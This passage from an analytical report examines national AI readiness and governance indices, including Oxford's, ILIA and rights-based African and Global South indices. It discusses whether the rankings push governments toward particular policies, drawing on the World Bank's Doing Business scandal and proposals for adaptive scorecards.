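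The high ranks of some small states also weaken the idea that powerful states run the indices for their own benefit. Singapore is 7th in the 2025 Oxford index, one place above China. Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, is 21st and has the highest Public Sector Adoption score, 99.63. Levy Yeyati found that Estonia ranked 5th on the IMF's index. Russia, a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, is 49th in the Oxford index, just behind Bahrain.

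Estonia and Singapore may do well because they have adopted the model that the indices reward, with digital government, open trade and policies that welcome foreign firms. If so, that would support the claim that the indices' content is slanted, but not the claim that powerful states control them. On the available evidence, no government appears to dictate the design of the Oxford, Stanford or Tortoise indices. The AGILE Index has the closest ties to a state, but even there the public evidence is of funding and shared personnel, not of officials choosing indicators.

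### The makers' defence

Index makers can say, first, that they work in the open. Oxford Insights offers its full dataset for download under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Stanford HAI describes the default weights in its *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* as the team's own view of what matters, and lets users replace them. This openness protects against hidden favouritism because outsiders can redo the calculations, but it has limits. A user in Honduras can raise the weight of any pillar but can't add Honduras to the tool's list of countries, or an indicator for which nobody has collected data.

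They can also point to their advisers. Oxford's six have experience across several regions. Two of them work on national AI programmes, in Bangladesh and Singapore, and the index helps to score the results of those programmes. That is a potential conflict of interest, but it also gives a voice to two countries that are not global powers.

The best defence of the indices is that some needs are the same everywhere. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* lists reliable electricity, internet access and strong education among the foundations for using AI, and few people in any country would disagree. According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026, Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and some 900 million people there are offline. A low connectivity score there reflects a shortage that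 people who can't get online already know about, rather than a foreign prejudice.

That argument covers power lines and schools, but not everything else on the lists. A clinic needs electricity to run a diagnostic tool, but it doesn't need its country to have a billion-dollar startup, low tariffs or a degree programme taught in English. So the makers have a strong case for part of each index, and the critics have a stronger case against particular indicators than against the whole exercise.

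### Should poorer countries build AI or adapt it?

Following the World Bank's own advice would change what the indices measure. Its 2026 report recommends that developing countries adopt existing AI tools first, then adapt them to local languages and conditions, and "advance" to building frontier models only if they can afford to. It emphasizes "small AI", which the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) defines as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. One example is crop advice by voice call for a farmer who can't read and doesn't own a smartphone. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026).

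If Gill is right, measuring whether farmers get useful advice would be a better test of AI readiness in most of the world than counting supercomputers.

Critics can object that this advice makes poorer countries permanent customers of a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, which would keep making the models and chips and setting the terms of sale. Oxford Insights' chief executive expects a sharper division in 2026 between "model makers" and "model takers". Critics can also say that the advice suits American exporters and comes from an institution in which the United States has the largest vote.

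The World Bank has a good argument on cost for adapting existing models. The big American cloud companies plan to spend more than the annual output of many countries. A government with unreliable electricity that tried to compete with them would probably waste money it needed for clinics and schools. The Bank's report also addresses dependence, warning that concentration creates risks and telling governments to make sure their systems work with several suppliers. Governments can follow the advice to adapt and still build up skills at home. For example, a government that spends at least $250,000 to retrain an existing model in its national languages is following the Bank's advice, and could also qualify for CNAS's catalogue of countries trying to depend less on foreigners.

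The objection is much stronger against renting a model than against adapting an open one. If a ministry rents access over the internet, the supplier can raise the price or cut off access. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, the ministry can keep running its own version even if the developer later goes bankrupt or falls out with the government. The World Bank reports that the open share of newly released notable models has fallen steadily since 2020, which it calls a "closing window", so the objection may grow stronger with time.

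An index could take account of both sides by scoring how easily a country could change supplier. Some of the information needed for this already exists. For each project in its catalogue, CNAS records the companies whose chips, cloud services or base models the project could not do without, and the countries where those companies are incorporated.

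## Do governments change course to climb the rankings?

A slanted index does little harm if governments ignore it. The claim that indices move countries towards the model of powerful states therefore depends on governments changing what they do because they are ranked. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder called this kind of response "reactivity" in a 2007 study of American law schools. A magazine ranked the schools partly on their students' test scores, and some schools moved scholarship money from applicants who needed it to applicants with high scores.

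Governments have several reasons to react to a ranking. A low rank can embarrass leaders in front of voters and rival states. Investors may use a rank as a shortcut when they choose where to put money, and donors may make aid depend on it. A minister whose department scores badly has a reason to fix something before the next edition. The best evidence that any of this happens comes from the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, which did not cover AI.

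### How Doing Business influenced governments

The World Bank's *Doing Business* scored countries on how quickly and cheaply a firm could complete tasks such as registering, getting a building permit and paying taxes. Countries earned almost no credit for protecting workers or the environment. From 2006 the Bank ranked every country it covered. Its staff had written a year earlier that a single rank creates pressure to reform, because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win."

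In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) tested whether the pressure worked. They searched a year of English-language news and found 51 stories, covering 26 countries, that quoted senior officials on the ranking. In half of those countries, officials had named a target. Indonesia wanted to go from 109th to 40th, and Russia from 120th to 20th. Serbia's prime minister said a place in the top 30 would attract investors. These are stated motives, and the search could find only governments that talked about the ranking.

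More than 50 countries had committees that used the scores to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, against 1.2 elsewhere. They rose 11 places while the others fell 13. They also climbed about twice as far per reform, which suggests that they picked reforms for their effect on the rank. The two groups had similar incomes, growth and starting ranks, but the comparison can't show that the ranking caused the extra reforms, because governments already keen to deregulate were probably more likely to set up a committee and there is no record of when each committee began.

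Doshi and colleagues then checked whether reform sped up when the full ranking appeared in 2006, using four measures of how hard it is to start a business in 134 countries. Two of the four fell below their steady yearly trend, the number of procedures by about 2% and the cost by about 5%. Both p-values are roughly 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The ranking also reached every country at once, so anything else that changed worldwide around 2006 could have produced the same break. But the Bank had published scores since 2002 and a list of the best and worst performers in 2005, so some governments may have reacted before 2006, and this test would miss them.

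The strongest causal evidence is about investors. Doshi and colleagues gave 150 investment professionals in the United States the same four facts about an unnamed emerging economy: 7% growth, 6% inflation, 10% unemployment and an income of $6,000 per person. One group was also told that the country ranked 30th in *Doing Business*, another that it ranked 130th, and a third was told no rank. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to recommend investing there.

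The group that saw 30th place gave ratings 1.13 points higher than the group that saw 130th. The group with no rank was 0.98 points above the 130th-place group and only 0.15 below the 30th-place group, a gap that could easily be chance. So a bad rank put investors off, but a good one did little to attract them. Doshi and colleagues say that the penalty for a bad rank, compared with no rank, was significant at the 0.01 level in all four of their tests. But their table gives a p-value of 0.096 for the test that adjusts for the investors' backgrounds, so that part of the result is less secure. The investors also had very little other information. The experiment shows that a rank can change a professional's opinion, but Doshi and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that a rank changes where money is invested.

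India is the clearest case. Narendra Modi promised to lift the country from 130th to 50th, and later promised 30th. A government department drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators, and the government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. It also began ranking India's states on a 98-point plan, which made state officials compete with each other. Modi's finance minister cited Bihar's 21st place to criticize its chief minister before an election there. India later climbed 30 places in a year. Doshi and colleagues think that Modi would have been a reformer without the index, but that it shaped which reforms his government chose. The close match between the proposals and the indicators is strong evidence that it did.

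There is less evidence on aid. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American agency, used some *Doing Business* indicators when deciding which poor countries received its grants. There is no well-known case of a donor using AI indices this way.

This is good evidence that an index can move governments towards a contested economic doctrine. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization objected that *Doing Business* ignored what deregulation did to workers. The World Bank eventually removed the labour indicators from the ranking, so pressure on the publisher can also change an index.

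### Governments also influence the rankings

Governments that want a higher rank have reason to lobby for one. In 2020 World Bank staff reported improper changes to the data for four countries in the *Doing Business* report. The Bank paused the report and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees and reviewed 80,000 documents for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

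| Country | Edition | What staff changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Three figures, on starting a business, legal rights and taxes | 78th instead of 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | A higher score for legal rights and less time to comply with a new tax | Passed Jordan to become the top improver |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | A tax figure, to match the Saudi change | None on its rank |
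| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Ignored reforms on three topics | Fell off the list of top improvers |

Chinese officials had complained repeatedly that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. At the time, the Bank's leaders were asking member states for more capital and needed China's support. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China fell seven places. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told staff to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, and it came to 70th. According to Machen and colleagues, the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled that out for political reasons and asked for other options. Staff then looked for figures they could plausibly revise, and China ended up with the same rank as the year before.

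Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim directly ordered improper changes. *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe* (2021) reports that Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings. The IMF's board later said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role.

Saudi Arabia had bought advice from the Bank, some of it on improving its *Doing Business* results, and Machen and colleagues concluded that a senior manager probably wanted to reward it. By contrast, the same manager suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the local firms that supplied the data, and he overruled staff who had checked most of the reforms and found them genuine. He maintained that he was right to do so. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reported that Azerbaijan would have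 been among the ten top improvers after corrections.

The World Bank (2021) cancelled *Doing Business* on 16 September, the day it released the investigation. The World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* notes that several other well-known indices used *Doing Business* data. The altered figures could therefore have spread to those indices before the cancellation.

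The China case meets one of the tests for control by a powerful state, since a draft changed after a government complained. But the change improved China's score without altering the criteria, and China had earlier led a failed effort to drop the rankings altogether. Machen and colleagues say their findings imply no misconduct by any government, so it was people at the Bank who acted improperly, to please important members and clients. Saudi Arabia's case suggests that a country doesn't need to be a global power to benefit from such treatment. Any AI index whose publisher also sells advice to governments has a similar conflict of interest, though no comparable tampering has been found.

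### Are governments "investing for the index" in AI?

Levy Yeyati says governments do change course to climb AI rankings, but the evidence is much weaker than for *Doing Business*. The best evidence is Saudi Arabia's national strategy for data and AI, which sets a target of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI and the top 10 for open data. King Abdullah also said in 2006 that he wanted a top-ten place in *Doing Business* by 2010. The AI target shows that the government wants a high rank, but not which policies it would have skipped without that goal. Saudi Arabia was also trying to depend less on oil, which gave it other reasons to spend on AI.

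Levy Yeyati also says that the United Arab Emirates set up its AI ministry and hired foreign experts partly to rise in innovation rankings. This is an outsider's reading of the government's motive, so it is closer to an anecdote than to firm evidence. The country appointed its AI minister in October 2017, the year the first index of governments' AI readiness came out, so there was hardly an AI ranking to climb, though general innovation rankings existed.

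The timing is a bigger problem for another of Levy Yeyati's examples. He argues that good scores on the IMF and AGILE indices reinforced the EU's ambition to regulate AI through its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. The first scores from both indices came out in 2024, so they may have encouraged the EU afterwards, but they came too late to explain the law.

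Another claim, from Levy Yeyati, is that several Latin American governments published AI strategies, often in English, to gain recognition in indices such as Oxford's, even when there was almost no money to carry them out. He calls the evidence "anecdotal" and names no country. A government might instead translate its strategy for foreign investors and donors.

When Saudi Arabia came first in its region in the 2025 Oxford index, Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025) quoted an official who credited a "deliberate whole-of-government approach". Like Kazakhstan's publicity about its own rise, this is only an anecdote. The official was also explaining how the policy led to the rank, which doesn't show that the government adopted the policy to climb the index.

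Egypt's new AI strategy coincided with a higher ranking in the Oxford index. The country launched the strategy, its second, in early 2025, and that December it scored a perfect 100 on Policy Capacity. Its overall score was only 57.5, which put it 51st, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. (These results predate Oxford Insights' January correction.) Egypt had been 65th the year before and 111th in 2019. Its communications minister credited the government's work, including the new strategy.

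But the index changed its method that year, so even the link between the strategy and the climb is uncertain. Under the weights behind the corrected results, Policy Capacity supplied 10 of Egypt's 57.5 points, and Egypt averaged about 53 on the other five pillars. A government that cared only about its rank would have gained more by working on infrastructure, which counts for more. But a strategy costs far less than a data centre, and Egypt may have wanted a strategy for reasons other than its rank.

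### South Africa's missing strategy

South Africa shows how little a strategy document can reveal. Its Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment in March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April. News24 then found that several academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious", as ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports. An AI system had apparently invented them. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed the problem and withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the problem was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

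Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy. In August, Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*, reported that the country was missing from the Bank's map of economies with a national AI strategy, and called this a direct consequence of the withdrawal. That may be right if the Bank counts drafts. Otherwise, South Africa would probably have been missing even without the scandal, because the draft was open for comment until 10 June and the government would have had less than two months to adopt a final version before the report on the map appeared. The public won't see a new draft before March 2027, according to Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*.

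South Africa had the same engineers, universities and computing power before and after it withdrew the draft policy. If nobody had checked the references and Cabinet had adopted the policy, an index that measures only whether a country has a strategy would have given South Africa full credit. Withdrawing the draft was the more responsible choice, but it earns no points on such an index.

A published strategy shows that a government has put AI on its agenda, and often that several ministries have agreed on who does what. Citizens can also hold ministers to it. But it doesn't show that the plan has a budget or staff, or that anyone is carrying it out, and it reveals little about how much officials use AI. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, based on a survey of 60 economies, finds that use is often informal and ahead of official guidance, with new ideas coming from countries at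 every income level. The Bank regards unsupervised use as a growing risk, so the lack of a policy is a real weakness, though a different one from being unable to use AI.

The 2023 Oxford index heavily rewarded governments for having an AI strategy, and producing one would have been among the cheapest ways to gain points. An indicator that measured how much of the promised money a government had spent, or how many of its deadlines it had met, would be harder to satisfy with a document alone, but the data would also be much harder to collect for 195 countries.

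### When ranking pressure helps

Reacting to a ranking can lead to useful reforms. If registering a company takes 27 days for no good reason, cutting that to one day helps the owner of a small shop, whatever the prime minister's motive. The World Bank (2020) defended *Doing Business* even while correcting its data, saying that the report helped countries build momentum for reform. A ranking can also help a leader overcome officials who profit from delays by making those delays public.

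Citizens can use rankings as well. Most people don't know how their government compares with others. In a separate experiment, Doshi and colleagues told Indian participants that their country ranked 130th and varied what they said about China's rank. People who read that China ranked high cared more about India's position and wanted the government to give business conditions higher priority. This supports the idea that rankings can lead citizens to put pressure on their government, though here the pressure came from rivalry with China, not from anything participants had learned about Indian business.

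How much the pressure to climb a ranking helps people depends on what the ranking measures. *Doing Business* mostly scored laws as written. Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison with surveys of firms, which found that companies in some low-ranked countries got building permits faster than companies in higher-ranked ones. Modi's opponent Rahul Gandhi similarly said the government should ask Indians whether business had become easier for them. In AI, a strategy that nobody funds helps hardly anyone, but a privacy law that a government passes to gain points can still protect people if courts enforce it.

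South Africa's experience supports both sides. The map gave a journalist a simple way to tell readers that their government had fallen behind, which is what defenders of rankings hope for. But News24's reporters found the invented sources by checking the references.

### How to test whether AI indices change policy

A convincing study would need a group of countries that an index left unranked for reasons unrelated to their policies. *Doing Business* never had such a group, because it released its full ranking to everyone at once. The publisher of a new AI index could create one by ranking a random half of the world's countries first and adding the rest two years later. Researchers could compare the two halves in the meantime.

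Researchers should record things the index scores, such as strategies and ethics rules, and things it doesn't, such as money spent on training civil servants or the number of clinics using AI. The people recording them shouldn't know which countries the index had ranked. If the ranked countries published more strategies but did no more of anything else, they would be trying to raise their scores. If both scored and unscored activities increased, the ranking would have pushed governments into something more useful. Cabinet papers and budget documents could show whether officials were considering the index.

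Even this study would miss small effects because there are so few countries. Suppose 30% of unranked governments adopted a strategy over the two years. With about 97 countries in each half, the study could reliably detect a difference only if roughly 50% or more of ranked governments did the same. Governments might also react to the older indices that already rank them, which would make the new index's effect look smaller than it is.

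A cheaper option is to study the changes that publishers make anyway. When Oxford Insights redesigned its index in 2025, it gave some items more weight and others less. Governments that chase their rank can be expected to shift their efforts towards the items that gained weight. Researchers could check whether countries that have set themselves a ranking target, such as Saudi Arabia, do this more than similar countries that haven't. The two groups would still differ in ambition and money, so the result would be less certain than a randomised trial's. But the study wouldn't need publishers' cooperation, and most of the data is already public.

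## Do regional and rights-based indices avoid the problem?

If publishers in a few rich countries choose criteria that suit those countries, one remedy is to have other people choose them. Four projects have tried some version of this. The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) compares countries within one region. The Global Index on Responsible AI, run from South Africa, scores how well governments protect human rights. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, offers governments a Readiness Assessment Methodology for examining their own countries. In July 2026 Lawyers Hub, an organisation based in Kenya, launched the Africa AI Governance Index.

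| Project | Who chose the criteria | Who paid | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIA 2025 | CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, and ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region | The EU | Scores and ranks for 19 countries |
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | A South African think tank, working from UNESCO and OECD texts | Canadian and British public bodies, and a Latin American development bank | Scores and ranks for 135 countries |
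| UNESCO's methodology | UNESCO | UNESCO and outside donors | A report on one country, with no rank |
| Africa AI Governance Index 2026 | Lawyers Hub, working from African Union texts and African ethics | Lawyers Hub, which has outside funders | Scores on 80 indicators for 54 states |

### ILIA keeps many of the usual criteria

CENIA and ECLAC built the *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) from more than 100 sub-indicators. In the total score, 40% comes from enabling factors such as networks, data and skills, 35% from research, development and adoption, and 25% from governance. An advisory committee of 70 people from 18 countries helped find and check data, and had ten days to comment on a draft. CENIA and ECLAC seem to have chosen the criteria themselves.

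Many of those criteria resemble those in the older indices. ILIA gives points for unicorns per head of population and for taking part in elite AI conferences. A new sub-indicator counts enrolments in 100 AI courses on Coursera, an American platform, including introductions to Google, Microsoft and Amazon products. Only three of the 100 titles show that the course is in Spanish, and none is in Portuguese, though some of the others may have translations. The sub-indicator does not count people who learn the same skills elsewhere, such as at a public college in Bolivia.

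But the team also measured things that global publishers mostly leave out, especially how much people use AI. Peru has the most visits to AI websites per internet user, 6.0 against 3.2 in Brazil, although Brazil has more than 90% of the region's high-performance computing. Soto and colleagues also looked for governments using AI to consult citizens and found none in eight countries. These measures partly answer Levy Yeyati's complaint that indices count patents and strategies but miss actual use. Some of the web-use data still came from outside the region, as RankmyAI's *Latin America’s AI Adoption in Focus* (2025) describes, but here it makes the region look more active.

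ILIA's team also fills some data gaps better than Oxford Insights did in 2023 and 2024, when it used income-group averages. For example, if a country has no figure for how many people use generative AI apps, ILIA's team estimates it from the time and money people there spend on them.

Adding new measures made the editions harder to compare. Venezuela's adoption score fell from 61.44 in 2024 to 35.17 in 2025. In 2024, AI use in industry made up 60% of that score and use in government 40%. In 2025, each counted for 25%, and two measures of AI use by the public made up the other half. Under the old formula, Venezuela would have scored about 49 in 2025, so roughly half of the fall comes from the new one. Soto and colleagues warn readers not to compare the two years directly.

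Being close to the region didn't prevent mistakes. In the 2024 edition, cells had shifted in a spreadsheet, so the team divided Colombia's unicorns by Chile's population. Correcting this and other errors lowered the regional average from 42.08 to 39.24 but hardly changed the ranking. Bolivia dropped from 16th to 18th, and the top 15 stayed in the same order. Because the team published its corrections, outsiders can see what seems to be another error in the corrections table, which gives Cuba 39.27 points for unicorns but lists none there.

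The EU paid for the 2025 edition through Global Gateway, its programme of investment abroad. The index gives little weight to AI law, which we would expect it to emphasise if the EU had used the money to promote its own approach. Regulation of AI makes up 0.75% of the total score, half its share in 2024, although a new indicator for personal data law adds 1.5%. In their foreword, Soto and Durán of CENIA complain that the region often puts regulatory debates first, in ways that could hold the technology back, a complaint more likely to come from an American technology lobbyist than an EU official.

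The project has EU funding, but it also has ties to American companies. CENIA and ECLAC thank staff at Google and Amazon Web Services for their support, and the main report, ECLAC's *ILIA 2025* (2025), includes case studies of both companies' products. There is no public evidence that either company chose any of the index's criteria.

ILIA seems to sort countries much as the global indices do. Chang, in *Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mature on Its Own*, compared ILIA scores for 17 countries with four global indices, which cover innovation, AI readiness, telecommunications and e-government, and found strong correlations with all four. Some of that agreement must reflect real differences between countries, since Chile has better networks than Honduras.

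### "Readiness for what, for whom, and on whose terms?"

*The epistemic readiness gap*, a 2026 article in the journal *AI & Society*, asks this question of ILIA. "Epistemic" means to do with knowledge. The article argues that a country can have the networks, engineers and institutions that an index rewards while most of its people have little say over what AI systems know about them, in which languages, and with what right of reply. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the article, describes how it sorted ILIA's sub-indicators along five lines, which amount to five tests:

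- **Languages and kinds of knowledge.** Do AI systems work in the languages people speak, and do they make room for more than one tradition of knowledge?
- **Participation.** Do the people affected influence decisions, or do they only attend meetings?
- **Access and appeal.** Can people understand what a system has decided about them, and challenge it?
- **Community data rights.** Do communities control the data about them?
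- **Trust.** Do people trust AI systems because of how the systems have treated them? (The existence of a law is weak evidence of this.)

The article finds that ILIA covers these matters unevenly, and the weights support that finding. Society's involvement in AI policy makes up about 3.1% of a country's score. Language coverage makes up about a quarter of 1%, as one of 14 items in one of the three parts of the data indicator. The profile of Venezuela lists weak English among the reasons for its low score on advanced talent. Counting English is defensible because it helps people read AI research, but a farmer who speaks only Quechua needs a service in Quechua more than the country needs another person who can read that research in English.

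The article proposes new sub-indicators on languages, appeals and community data rights. The language indicator could record the share of residents who can use a public AI service in the language they speak at home. The data rights indicator could record whether a community can stop ministries or companies from using its records. Appeals are harder to score. If only a few people challenge automated decisions, the decisions may be good, or people may not know that they can complain. An index would need to count how many people knew about the appeal process, how many appealed and how many got an answer.

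*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) tries to score languages instead of countries, with an index that combines data on language tools, digital infrastructure and social conditions for all attested languages. The index's weights come from a survey of experts in language technology, and its makers warn that a high score doesn't mean a community wants the tools. The index can help answer "for whom", but speakers would still have to answer "on whose terms".

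Recoding an index in this way can show what the index leaves out, but not whether the missing items would change any country's rank or whether governments would act on them. Someone would have to score the 19 countries on the new items to find out.

### A rights-based index moves the countries around

The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI came out in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, as Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people* reports. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the team turned international commitments, including UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the OECD's principles, into indicators and checked the framework with civil society groups. It then hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence.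 The indicators cover policy, the work of civil society, and wider conditions in the country. The second edition distinguishes more sharply between having a policy and carrying it out.

The results are a mixture of the familiar and the unexpected. All of the top ten countries are European. Countries in the Global North average 55 and those in the Global South 27. But Brazil (63.3), Chile (61.91), Uruguay (56.99) and Colombia (54.74) all score above the United States (53.34), and Nigeria (45.93) scores above both Singapore (45.21) and China (43.58). Singapore and China are both in Oxford's top ten. (Brazil, Chile and Uruguay also lead ILIA, with Chile first, so there is no need to suspect the Chilean team of favouring its own country.)

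The index also covers topics that most readiness scores leave out. Only 18% of countries require public disclosure of the algorithmic systems their governments use. The researchers found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries. While 72 countries have policies on retraining workers, only 39 have policies that protect workers' rights.

This index may also carry the priorities of powerful states, but UNESCO's Recommendation has a broader basis than the OECD's principles, because all of UNESCO's member states, 193 at the time, adopted it in 2021. A critic can still object that diplomats agreed to the text, not the people it protects. But asking a government to reveal which algorithms decide who gets welfare payments does not seem to reflect a foreign prejudice.

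The think tank is concerned that 78% of the policy cases it found in the Global South are non-binding, compared with 42% in the North. But an index that looks for AI policies could miss countries that protect people well through older general laws or local courts. Local experts should catch some of these protections, but only if the indicators include a place to record them.

Most of the funding comes from the global North. The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the Canadian body that helped Oxford Insights extend its index to the whole UN, also funded this one, along with Britain's foreign ministry. The first edition also had American and French support, according to IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*. There is no sign here that funders got better scores in return, since Britain ranks 7th but Canada scores 55.17, below three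 Latin American countries.

Nine days after the Cape Town release, a Chinese centre launched an index of AI governance. It ranked the United States first and China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), and credited China with balanced growth and with sharing AI's benefits globally. Neither country reached the top 15 in the South African index, which is also presented as a measure of governance, so the term evidently has no more of an agreed meaning than "readiness" does.

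### UNESCO's method has no ranking

UNESCO published its methodology in 2023 to help governments apply the Recommendation. A government that agrees to an assessment gets a long list of questions about its laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technology. Researchers in the country gather the answers, some of which are figures and others descriptions, and consult people there. The result is a report with recommendations. Donors including the EU and Japan have helped pay for assessments. Because UNESCO wrote the questions, it chose the criteria for assessing each country.

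A report like this can explain that a privacy law exists but the regulator has no staff, or that a health service fails in the north because it works only in the capital's main language. A score would hide both facts. Levy Yeyati credits the method with attention to inclusion and local conditions, and uses it to illustrate a trade-off. The more closely an assessment describes a country's own institutions, the harder it is to compare that country with others.

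If one report calls the appeals process "slow" and another calls it "limited", a reader can't tell which country's citizens are worse off. A government that helps assess itself may also prefer gentle wording, but it has less reason to exaggerate than if a rank depended on the result.

### An index researched by Africans

Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap* presents the Africa AI Governance Index as Africa measuring itself. Ninety-seven fellows, working in their own countries, scored 54 states on 80 indicators grouped into eight weighted pillars. The criteria draw on the African Union's AI strategy, its Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, and ethical traditions such as Ubuntu, which holds that people are who they are through their relationships with others. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers only 39 African countries, but even the Africa AI Governance Index presumably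 leaves out the Sahrawi Republic, as Oxford's index does.

Every part of the continent scored highest on strategy and lowest on implementation. About 15 states have adopted a national AI framework and 24 more are drafting one, but few have set aside money for it or created an independent body to oversee it. The other two indices show a similar gap. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, only 21% of the African policy cases are legally enforceable. ILIA counts nine countries with national strategies, but only a few have a budget or a plan for carrying them out. Three teams using different methods found this gap, so it is probably real. It is also another reason not to reward a strategy document as heavily as the 2023 Oxford index did.

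Working conditions are the best example of a criterion that comes from African experience. Many Africans label the data that AI models learn from, or screen violent material for online platforms. Lawyers Hub reports that none of the national AI strategies it assessed deals specifically with the conditions of data labelling or platform work. An index that measures who builds AI and who adopts it would leave out these workers, although the builders depend on them.

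Lawyers Hub also concludes that most African countries are too small to control computing, data infrastructure and AI rules alone, and that groups of neighbouring states are the smallest workable unit. Yet its index scores countries one at a time. If the conclusion is right, a low national score for computing may do little to help a government decide what to do next, because the sensible project is a data centre shared with its neighbours.

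Other criteria resemble those used elsewhere. The index scores countries on bias audits and assessments of how algorithms might affect people, which European and North American regulators also favour. Such criteria can still suit Africa, but to show that Ubuntu shaped the scores, Lawyers Hub would need to identify an indicator on which a country scored higher or lower than it would have under another ethical tradition.

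Regional makers have changed some criteria and kept others. ILIA's makers added AI use but kept unicorns, and Lawyers Hub's fellows added data labelling but kept bias audits. Some of the overlap exists because people everywhere need electricity and protection from unfair decisions. Some probably exists because the makers use the same data and want the same credibility, as Erkkilä found with the older indices. The question a team sets out to answer seems to matter more than where the team is based. The South African team ranked Nigeria above China because it asked about rights, while the Latin American team asked a fairly standard question and produced a fairly standard ranking.

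### Letting each country choose its own track

Levy Yeyati's 2025 design for an Adaptive AI Readiness Scorecard would let countries choose part of what they measure. Every country would measure its foundations, which are digital infrastructure, skills, institutions and basic economic conditions, and its capacity to adapt, for example whether it changes policies that don't work. Each government would then choose one or more of four tracks, which cover AI innovation, economic growth, social resilience, and the use of AI for development. It would set the weights after consulting businesses, civil society and others. The scorecard would not rank countries.

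Suppose two countries, C and D, adopt the scorecard. C wants to produce leading AI research, and D wants better public services. The measures below come from Levy Yeyati's list of examples, but the figures and targets are made up.

| | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the common foundations | 70 | 50 |
| Track | Innovation | Development |
| Measure | Citations per AI paper, relative to the world average | Share of public services that use AI |
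| Current level | 0.9 | 30% |
| Country's own target | 1.5 | 40% |
| Progress towards target | 60% | 75% |

D is closer to its target than C but isn't necessarily doing better, because the two percentages measure different things against targets that the countries set for themselves. If D raised its target to 60% of services, its progress would fall from 75% to 50% without any service getting worse. For the same reason, two countries on the same track couldn't be compared by their progress unless they also agreed on a target. D could compare itself with its past, but only until a new government switched tracks.

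The foundation scores, 70 and 50, still look comparable. But Levy Yeyati also wants to adjust indicators for a country's stage of development, because smartphones in half of households, for example, mean something different in rural Mali than in Singapore. If the scorecard gives Mali more points than Singapore for the same figure, the foundation scores stop being comparable too. Publishing the unadjusted figures next to the scores would easily solve this.

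Without comparisons between countries, researchers would find it harder to learn which policies work. A trade union in D couldn't use the scorecard to show that workers are better protected in C, because neither government chose the track that covers worker protection. But a government gets a diagnosis that fits its goals. Levy Yeyati points out that Uruguay could close its gaps in digital government without having to beat Estonia.

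He accepts that the scorecard alone would risk fragmentation, and suggests using it alongside a conventional composite index with six pillars and a ranking. This would restore the comparison, but also the temptation to "invest for the index". A minister who wants good publicity would probably announce the rank and leave the scorecard to officials.

The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) approved a US$600,000 grant for the scorecard in June 2026, according to its *Adaptive AI Readiness Scorecard for Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026). One aim is a more accurate diagnosis that accounts for each country's context. Levy Yeyati insists that the results should never become a condition for loans, and that regional banks should give technical help without scoring anyone. Those limits may be hard to maintain because the IDB is itself a lender, and the United States holds about 30% of its votes.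 Even without a formal condition, staff who design a loan could read the diagnosis.

### Is a national government's choice a local one?

A choice by Peru's government is more local than one by a consultancy in Britain, and an elected government has some right to set national priorities. But the government is also one of the parties that an AI index should examine. Any of the 35 governments facing credible evidence of misuse could choose the innovation track, which would not measure it, and then report excellent progress. Levy Yeyati would also run a conventional index, whose pillar for inclusion and ethics might reveal some of the problem.

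Consultation is supposed to prevent this, but many governments have little experience of it. The Global Center on AI Governance found working arrangements for civil society to take part in AI governance in only 36 of 135 countries. In ILIA, Venezuela ranks joint ninth of 19 countries for involving society with a score of zero, so 11 countries must have scored zero. A ministry that has never consulted the public could easily invite a few business associations and a university and call the result a national choice.

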